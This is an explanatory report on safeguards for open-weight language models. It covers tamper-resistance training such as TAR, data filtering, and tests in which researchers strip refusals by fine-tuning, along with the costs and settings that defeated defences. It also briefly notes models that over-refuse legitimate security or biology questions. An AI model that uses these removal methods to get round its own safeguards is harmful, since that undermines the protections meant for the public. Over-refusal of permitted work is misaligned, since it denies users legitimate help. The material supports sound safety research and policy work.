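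As with WizardLM 2, deleting an original does not remove the copies. 10a Labs found that those who remove safeguards and those who redistribute the results are mostly different people, and that three accounts had made about half of all the compressed copies. One of those accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models.

These figures are weak evidence of harm, because people remove refusals for many reasons, including fiction, security research and irritation with models that refuse too much. 10a Labs also looked at 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, since they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Most of the models are fairly small. The most common size was 3 to 8 billion weights, which a good laptop can run. Tse and colleagues think misuse of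 the very largest open models is more likely to come from well-resourced groups, because of the hardware and skill those models need.

### Rehearsing the attack

If a developer knows that people will fine-tune its model to remove a safeguard, it can simulate the attack before release and train the model to withstand it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) does this with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The method is designed for attackers who have the weights and can fine-tune them freely, but have limited computing power. It is not meant to stop anyone who could pay a large fraction of the original training cost, because they could simply train a model without safeguards.

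TAR has two nested loops. The inner loop plays the attacker and the outer loop plays the developer.

1. The developer starts by adding an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to resist tampering. To restrict knowledge useful for weapons, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model so that its internal activity on such text resembled random noise.
2. In the inner loop, the training program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, to bring the dangerous knowledge back. It does this for several attacks, which differ in the data they use.
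3. The program checks each attacked copy on dangerous text and calculates a loss, which is high if the attack worked.
4. In the outer loop, the program estimates which changes to the original weights would have made the attacks less successful. It also estimates which changes would preserve the model's performance on ordinary text. It combines the two and takes one small step.
5. The program discards the attacked copies and begins again with the adjusted weights. For dangerous knowledge, it went through 750 rounds.

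In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[ L_TR( attack(θ) ) ] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss from step 3, and E is its average over the simulated attacks. L_retain measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost before anyone attacks it. The two λs are fixed numbers that set how much each goal counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ to 4 for resistance and 1 for retained ability. The developer wants a model that works well as published and still lacks the dangerous knowledge after someone has tried to train it back in.

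The term for retained ability has two parts of its own:

L_retain(θ) = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖² ]

L_LM is the usual next-word prediction loss on a piece of ordinary text x. The other part is a penalty that grows as the model's internal activity on that text, h_θ(x), moves further from its activity after step 1, h_θ₀(x).

Step 4 uses a shortcut because calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome would require tracing its influence through all 64 steps of every attack, which may not be feasible. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the original weights, so the program can measure the slope of the loss at the attacked copy and apply it directly to the original.

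The choice of L_TR also mattered a great deal. An older method aimed to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. Rewarding the attacked copy for being as unsure as possible about the next word of a dangerous text worked better, and the simulated attacker failed throughout its run.

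They tested TAR on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge as a proxy for knowledge of weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. They then attacked the model in 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table gives their results for biology. RMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge.

| Model | Biology questions before attack | Biology questions after attack (average) | General knowledge before attack |
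|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

RMU performed almost as well as TAR before the attacks, but not after them. TAR's scores for chemistry and cybersecurity also stayed close to random guessing after the attacks. TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 64% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% with the ordinary chat model. The results on hazardous knowledge were still an advance in 2024, when some researchers thought the problem could not be solved.

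### Other ways to make safeguards last

TAR starts from a form of unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. RMU is another form of unlearning. A model that merely refuses to share knowledge still has it, so an attacker can release it. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. But Casper and colleagues report that attackers have repeatedly undone leading unlearning and safety-training methods within dozens of steps of further training.

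Several methods alter the model's internal activity. Representation noising, or RepNoise, pushes the activity that harmful questions produce towards random noise at every layer of the network, so that later layers receive no useful signal. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. A related method, circuit breakers, redirects the internal activity that leads to harmful output. CRL, a newer method, extends circuit breakers by training the model to make its harmful and harmless activity more distinct.

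Other methods also simulate attacks during training, but not the same attack as TAR. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity and teaches it to behave well anyway. ReFAT simulates the removal of the refusal pattern. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers have so far trained against narrow sets of attacks, and suggest that training against a wider variety might give protection that generalises better.

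In some work from 2025, researchers teach the model false beliefs about dangerous procedures, so that an attacker who gets past the refusals receives wrong instructions. Casper and colleagues think this could complement refusal training and unlearning, but they note that the false belief may not hold when someone phrases the question differently, that the method is hard to scale up, and that changing one belief can disturb others. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which has held up better than unlearning in some tests.

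*ShallowDefend* deals more directly with the original weakness, which is that ordinary safety training concentrates its effect in the first few words of an answer. It has the model assess the request before answering, which spreads the effect over the whole assessment. It mainly targets manipulation over several turns of conversation, and success against that doesn't establish that it would withstand fine-tuning.

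Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five defended with methods such as TAR, circuit breakers, CRL and ReFAT. For every model, they found at least one highly effective attack that left most of the model's general ability intact.

### Claimed and measured resistance

Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences have held for only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers tested them.

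The gap between the two figures looks bigger than it is because one is in examples and the other is in training steps. A model usually processes a batch of examples in each step. With 32 examples per batch, 10,000 examples take about 313 steps. A developer who claims resistance to 10,000 examples and a tester who breaks the model after 300 steps could be describing nearly the same amount of training. Hossain and colleagues nevertheless give both figures in steps when they cite this comparison.

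For TAR, the claim and the later test are both measured in training steps, and the model fell short of the claim. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then tested the published TAR model for biology. They used the TAR team's own code to run three of the original attacks, each of 1,000 steps, but repeated each attack five times with different random numbers. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the biology score back to about 45%. Some of the new runs gave similar results, but in the most successful run of each attack, the score rose above 60%, close to that of the original Llama model. A later version of the TAR paper, which cites Qi, Wei and colleagues and thanks several of them for discussions,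 claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

RepNoise had the same problem. Its developers' code always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order. When Qi, Wei and colleagues ran the same attack five times with the examples shuffled, some runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

The two sides differ partly because they measured different things. Tamirisa and colleagues reported an average over many attacks, which shows how a typical attempt turns out, but an attacker can make many attempts and keep the best. Many of the attacks in the average were also similar. Of the 28 that the early version used for biology, 20 applied the same kind of fine-tuning to the same dataset with different settings. The team itself had found that a common form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power largely broke the safeguard, but a single bad result has little effect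 on an average of 28.

A defence can also overfit to the attacks used to train it. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that TAR seemed to work largely by making the first few steps of an attack unstable, so that the attacker's training damaged the model. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss function to try to avoid a similar problem. Routine changes to the attacker's training settings removed the instability, and the biology score then recovered reliably.

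The most serious finding is that much of the dangerous knowledge came back when Qi, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on harmless text from the set that TAR was supposed to leave alone. After similar fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. Harmless text cannot teach a model about pathogens it knows nothing about, so the knowledge must have been in the weights all along, and the defences had only made it harder to reach.

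An ordinary test can underestimate the knowledge left in a model. An early release of the TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions, the score expected from guessing. When Qi, Wei and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%. The TAR team's next release no longer had this fault, but it responded more cautiously to harmless biology questions.

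Anyone who wants to use these results for regulation has to decide what a claim of resistance should specify. Qi, Wei and colleagues offer burglar-proof safes as a model. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Someone may still be able to open the safe, but buyers can compare the rating with what they expect burglars to bring. A developer could likewise state which kinds of tampering its model withstands and for how long. But attackers on the internet choose their own tools, and a model that resists one kind of fine-tuning may fail against another.

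### What resistance costs

TAR lowered the model's general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average across the three subjects. The loss was largest for biology, where the score fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Guessing alone earns 25%, so the model lost about 30% of its margin above chance. The version of TAR for refusals cut the model's score on a ten-point conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3.

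Qi, Wei and colleagues found that the TAR model also performed notably worse on a wider range of tasks, and that it even answered some harmful requests the original Llama model would have refused. TAR's loss of capability is not unusual. Casper and colleagues report that models whose defences withstand several rounds of fine-tuning tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

This is a commercial problem for developers because users choose between open models partly on test scores, and few would pick a model that scored ten points lower because it was trained to prevent misuse by other people. If only one company adopted TAR, it would probably lose users to its competitors. That loss might be worth accepting if the protection were strong, but developers cannot currently show that it is.

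Partial protection could still be useful against accidents. A defence that fails against a determined attacker might hold when a hospital fine-tunes a model on discharge letters, because the hospital is not searching for settings that break the safeguards. Qi, Wei and colleagues would count this as progress if developers said plainly that they were offering only partial protection. However, their results with harmless examples suggest that RepNoise, at least, would not reliably prevent accidents.

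Against deliberate attackers, the number of training steps needed to remove a safeguard matters less than the time and money those steps take. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and tens of dollars, though the largest models need far more hardware. Collecting suitable training data might slow an attacker down more than the computing does, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear by how much. An attacker also has to succeed only once, because they can then upload the altered model for others to run without any skill or training data.

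## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering the training data, which means removing documents on a hazardous subject before pre-training begins. Refusal training and unlearning come later and tend to leave the knowledge in the weights. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it, which takes more data and computing than undoing those later methods. Filtering has produced some of the most durable safeguards yet for open-weight models, but someone who already has the right data can still undo them with little computing.

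### A filter in two stages

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and removed text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. Having a large AI model read all the hundreds of millions of documents would have cost too much, so they designed a filter with a cheap first stage and a more careful second one.

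1. A language model drew up a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. A program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set.
2. A small text classifier, which the researchers had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each was to be hazardous. Documents that scored above a threshold were out.

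A hospital leaflet that mentioned pathogens and one other listed term would go to the second stage and probably be kept. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

For most of pre-training, O'Brien and colleagues used the blocklist alone, which removed 8.4% of the documents, many of them harmless. They tried both stages on the last part of the data, where the classifier reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

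O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one of the same design, trained on the same amount of text. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the biology test, which did not show them the answer options side by side. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology. They also withstood fine-tuning on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words), more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly defeated circuit breakers. A hospital that fine-tuned a filtered model on its discharge letters would therefore be unlikely to restore the missing biology by accident.

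These models were weaker than other open models of their size, and the tests measured textbook-style knowledge, which is only a rough proxy for the ability to make a weapon.

### The price of putting the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard at under $100, even at ten thousand steps. One fine-tuning run took about ten hours on a single high-end chip, which rents for around $5 an hour. As with other safeguards, collecting the data may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. Another team had spent more than $200,000 assembling the papers and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used. Those were fairly harmless stand-ins, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect.

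Filtering offers little protection when the missing data are easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text and can predict the effects of mutations. Developers of such models often leave out viruses as a precaution, and the team did the same. This made their largest model, with 3 billion weights, clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but did not affect its performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning it on the missing sequences, which came from a standard database, fully restored its performance for between $47 and $79.

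*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found faster recovery than *Deep Ignorance*, but it used a different measure and much smaller models. It removed medical documents, as a harmless substitute for dangerous ones, from the training data of a model with about 1 billion weights. After fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the filtered model predicted the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The figure in *Deep Ignorance* was 300 million tokens. A model can probably improve its predictions partly by picking up the style of medical papers, without learning enough medicine to answer exam questions.

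Glarou and Jaggi made the knowledge harder to restore by using some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They did this for one training step after every 50 ordinary ones. With the largest model, an attacker then needed about 2.1 million tokens to restore the knowledge, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. With the smallest model, the increase was only threefold, so the method may work even better at commercial scale, although nobody has yet shown this.

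### Filtering that achieved little

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss with less success. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company reused the filters for weapons-related material it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test whether the cut had worked, they trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing, then compared the two. o4-mini is a hosted OpenAI model with similar general abilities, but its biology data had not been reduced in the same way. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology than its general ability would predict, but it did not.

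Casper and colleagues count this as a failure of one implementation of filtering. But the comparison mainly tested removing half of the relevant papers, and a model trained on the other half may still learn most of what the papers have in common. *Deep Ignorance* removed every document that its blocklist caught.

A classifier's test score can also be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared several classifiers on sample documents written by an AI model. When they added the best-scoring classifier to their filter as a second check, the resulting model did slightly better on dangerous questions than a model trained without filtering. A simpler filter, built on the second-best classifier, cut the model's score on those questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would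 earn 25%, so this removed about a third of the model's margin above chance.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well on narrow scientific topics, and less well still on propensities, meaning general tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. Some models trained without toxic text have been easier to manipulate with clever wording than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how precise the behaviour has to be. A protocol for growing a virus contains exact details that appear in few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere.

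Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of filtering a company has done. Casper and colleagues complain that the documents developers publish about their models often omit how much data they removed and how much computing they used to do it. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies could certainly filter their data this way but were "incredibly secretive" about whether they did.

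### Knowledge that arrives in a document

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers made them much worse at using it, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

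They point out that a person who can give a model the right document could also just read it, so the model may add little. This is reasonable for a single abstract, but less reassuring when a model can search the web, read fifty papers and combine them into a plan. Wallace and colleagues report that web browsing substantially raises models' scores on tests of biological risk, which suggests that the risk depends on what a model can look up as well as what it learned in training.

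### Separating dangerous ability from general ability

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* discard a whole document even if only part of it is dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead, again using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was about one thirtieth. The finer filter slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject, and had no noticeable effect on more distant ones. The developer could still train the model to refuse medical questions, despite a worry that a model might need to know a subject to recognise it.

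Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but keeps it in separate weights. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small group of extra weights, called a module, to each layer of the network for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on virology, the training program always updates the virology module but updates the general weights only sometimes. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in its module, which the developer can delete before publishing the model.

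They tested this method, called GRAM, on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out the subject, even after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens. They expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the ability from either kind of model. GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. A filter lets through any dangerous document it fails to recognise, but GRAM can still steer much of what the model learns from such a document into the right module.

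Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the larger aim as separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. The company, which publishes the open-weight Inkling models, hopes this is possible for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. It says the approach might fail because a model that reasons well could work out for itself what the filter removed, and because there may be no clear line between dangerous technical knowledge and ordinary knowledge.

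Both problems are worse in cybersecurity than in biology. To fix a flaw, a programmer has to understand how someone could exploit it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tests a method that marks hazardous text with a special token instead of deleting it. For biology, general text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge, but for cybersecurity the researchers had to add thousands of harmless security documents because the model otherwise tended to refuse legitimate questions.

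The hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suggest that removing security documents from the training data might not be enough to keep a model from learning to hack. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. The model had presumably read plenty about security during pre-training, so this does not prove that a filter would have failed. But a developer that wanted to remove every source of the skill might also have to remove programming material, and few people would want the resulting model.

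Roland and colleagues measured GRAM's success with cybersecurity by how well the model predicted the text of cybersecurity papers, but a model could do badly at that and still find flaws in code. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

### Requiring the filtering or requiring the ignorance

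Filtering training data is a clear example of a development process that has a measurable effect on the finished model. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* differed only in their data, so the gap between their biology scores came from the developer's decision about what to leave out. An inspector could measure such a score with only the weights and enough hardware. But most commercial models have no unfiltered version to compare against, so the inspector could find that a model lacked this knowledge without knowing why.

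A law could require developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of their training data, which would be a process rule, or require published models to lack that knowledge, which would be a product rule. For dangerous virology, the process rule might require a developer to remove virology papers with a filter that catches 95% of a sample of them. The product rule might require a published model to score no more than 30% on a secret multiple-choice test with four options per question, even after an inspector has fine-tuned it on a fixed amount of virology.

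One company's filter catches 97% of the sample, so the company passes the filtering rule. But its model is large and reasons well, and it learns enough from ordinary biology textbooks and the papers the filter missed to score 45%, which fails the ignorance rule. A second company trains on all the virology papers with a method like GRAM, deletes the module and publishes a model that scores 28%. This model is the safer of the two and passes the ignorance rule, but the company fails the filtering rule because it didn't remove the papers from the training data.

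Filtering the training data does not guarantee that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss, but the model's biology performance was still on trend, and Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier contributed to their least useful filter. A rule requiring filtering would ban documents that GRAM and *DETER* need for training. It would also burden the developer of a tiny poetry model that could never have learned virology.

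Under the ignorance rule, a developer learns whether it has complied only after an expensive training run, and may have to start again if the model fails. A fixed limit also becomes harder to meet as models grow. Roland and colleagues found that filtering reduced knowledge of the removed subjects more in larger models, compared with unfiltered models of the same size, but that the larger models still had more of that knowledge than small ones did.

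A test for dangerous knowledge can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on the standard biology test would score 46%, so they had to remove questions that a model could guess. The inspector also has to fine-tune the model first, in case it still holds knowledge that an ordinary test would miss. Even then, a better-equipped attacker might recover more of it.

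For virology, the ignorance rule is still the better of the two, because it measures what the regulator cares about and an inspector can apply it without trusting a secretive company's records. Those records would be useful supporting evidence, especially for subjects that have no good test. However, neither rule would catch a model that knows no virology but can make expert use of the papers a user gives it. The regulator could add an open-book test, but models with any of the defences in *Deep Ignorance* would fail it once the inspector had fine-tuned them.

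## Testing what others could turn a model into before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test the model for dangerous abilities, as developers of hosted models do. But an ordinary test covers only the version to be published, and other people can train that version into something more dangerous. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model towards misuse to estimate how dangerous others could make it. Few developers have published such a worst-case fine-tuning test since.

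### Why a low score can mislead

One of the tests OpenAI used requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The published gpt-oss scores about 0% because it refuses to answer. A copy that OpenAI trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. Without the second score, the first could have suggested that the model had no useful knowledge.

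A test of the published version therefore gives only a lower limit on the danger. Tse and colleagues advise developers to consider the whole range of derivatives that others could make, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to analyse the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Most derivatives will be harmless, like the hospital's model for discharge letters, but the tester is looking for the most dangerous one that somebody could realistically make.

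Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into four groups: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional engineering teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's. Because ordinary users can download models that a professional team has altered, a developer can't limit testing to what ordinary users could do themselves.

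Tse and colleagues say simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on the danger, but the bound holds only for attackers who do no better than the tester. Someone with better data or a cleverer method could produce a more dangerous model.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, in biology and cybersecurity. They did not test whether it could speed up AI research, which OpenAI also tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and would remain so after a little more training. They imagined a skilled attacker who had good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

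OpenAI first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for successful answers. During this training, the model could browse the web for biology tasks and run programs for cybersecurity tasks. The cybersecurity tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI published only an outline of the training and kept the resulting weights private.

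Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy requires stronger precautions. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table shows the fine-tuned gpt-oss's results on OpenAI's four biology tests.

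| Biology test | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating threats | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
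| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Worse | Clearly better |

The model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even after extra training aimed at that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

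The cybersecurity training achieved little. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and o3 stayed ahead. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, every model scored 0% unless it had hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so training it not to refuse did not help. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly and had trouble using its tools.

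An attacker can also try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if given 367 attempts at each. That might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own computers, but hundreds of failed attempts on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

They acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case, because their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pre-training.

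### How the results affected the release

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune it to High capability and whether publishing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either domain. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. According to Wallace and colleagues, these results contributed to the decision to publish, but OpenAI also considered threat models and available safeguards.

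METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. For example, OpenAI corrected an early version of the protocol test that had overestimated performance, then ran all the models again. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days.

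METR also asked for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI has not published. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or its reasons for choosing them. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss usually performed slightly worse than o3. Without the criteria, the public cannot tell how far below the threshold that put gpt-oss.

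OpenAI did not ask METR to consider people who might modify the model with more resources than the attacker OpenAI had imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might have no bad intentions, but other people could misuse the retrained model.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, or how much gpt-oss would add to the risk from models already available. The European Code's exemption from guarding weights is also based on marginal risk. If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, withholding gpt-oss protects people very little. Wallace and colleagues emphasized this comparison more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because OpenAI would have few ways to intervene once the weights were public.

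OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss towards misuse but did not do the same to DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen, so its comparison underestimated what those models could become. The comparison therefore overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, which is a safer error than understating it. But test scores do not capture everything that makes a model useful to an attacker. If two models score the same but one is much easier to run or fine-tune, publishing the easier one could still add risk.

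A more serious objection is that small increases add up. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, a score of 60 would be unacceptable, and developers publish only models that beat the best existing one by no more than 3 points. Seven releases, each 3 points above the last, would raise the best score to 61 without any developer breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues give the same warning and recommend that developers regularly review the cumulative trend.

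Each new model also becomes part of the baseline for the next. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a new open-weight programming model with three others, including gpt-oss-120b, and finds it generally no more dangerous, so this release did not raise the baseline. But the baseline is rising quickly. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026.

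An absolute limit would stop the gradual climb if every developer kept to it. But once one company publishes a model that scores 61, its competitors can argue that their own 61-point models add no further risk, and they will be largely right. The limit therefore matters mainly for the first model to cross it, which could come from any company in any country.

### How easily the safeguards come off

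OpenAI's study measured how capable gpt-oss would be without its safeguards. TamperBench, a set of tests released in February 2026, measures how well a model's refusals survive tampering. Hossain and colleagues, who created it, applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Two imitate accidental tampering by fine-tuning the model on harmless data, six deliberately fine-tune it on harmful data, and one disturbs its internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights.

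For each combination of model and attack, the researchers made 40 attempts with different settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored harm from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied with dangerous requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. They also gave each altered model a general knowledge test and discarded any that had lost more than 10% of its original score, since a model that agrees to everything but has lost most of its knowledge may not be much use to a criminal. Without this limit, the most harmful version of one Qwen model scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59% before the attack.

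All 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack for 14 of them was a type of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply with prompts that make refusing conflict with being helpful. It averaged 0.84, but plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, so an attacker would not have needed the more elaborate method. Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage. One Llama model averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

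TAR, which simulates attacks during training, lowered the worst harm score by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Larger models were no safer after the same kind of attack. A Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 for harm, compared with 0.83 for its relative with 8 billion.

The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes the 21 models as among the most popular open-weight models. They are small, with no more than about 8 billion weights each, and five are defended versions such as TAR. A small model may comply with a dangerous request and give a convincing answer that is wrong. TamperBench is therefore good evidence that refusals do not last, but much weaker evidence of how much harm the altered models could do. Hossain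 and colleagues also did not test models whose developers had filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

### Which developers have published worst-case tests

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. Thinking Machines has since reported such a test for Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it released in July 2026. The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that these versions offered no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

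This test was narrower than OpenAI's, at least as Thinking Machines describes it, because the company removed refusals but did not train the models to be better at biology or hacking. The company also published its conclusion without the supporting scores. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants" and gives results for dozens of other tests, but none for those variants. Readers have to take the company's word for the conclusion, though four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

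When Meta tested its programming model, it did not fine-tune the model for misuse. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it intended to try such tests in future. The assumption may be true of most malicious users, but they could still download a version that an expert has modified. Meta noted that a fuller test of the model's hacking ability would include malicious fine-tuning, because some models had given general advice when they might have been able to carry out the attack.

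Testing designed for open-weight models is rare. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation approaches they proposed. One family met all four, and most met none.

### What a pass mark would have to specify

A regulator that wanted more than a developer's own conclusion could set a pass mark for tamper resistance. The regulator would have to specify the attacker's budget, the changes the attacker may make, the harm being measured, and how much general ability a modified model must keep to count.

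Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, finances and available time. Zhang wants developers to commit to their assumptions about the attacker before they test, as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. Otherwise a developer could test first and then choose an attacker that its model withstands.

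Suppose a regulator sets a limit for virology, using the same kind of secret four-option test as the ignorance rule. No derivative may score above 40% if it keeps at least 90% of the original model's general knowledge score. The inspector may fine-tune any of the weights, gets a free collection of virology papers and can make as many attempts as the computing budget allows. A company submits a model called Rowan. The results below are invented, and the cost assumes a high-end chip rents for $5 an hour.

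| Computing budget | Hours on one chip | Highest virology score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Rowan as submitted) | 0 | 27% | Pass |
| $100 | 20 | 31% | Pass |
| $1,000 | 200 | 38% | Pass |
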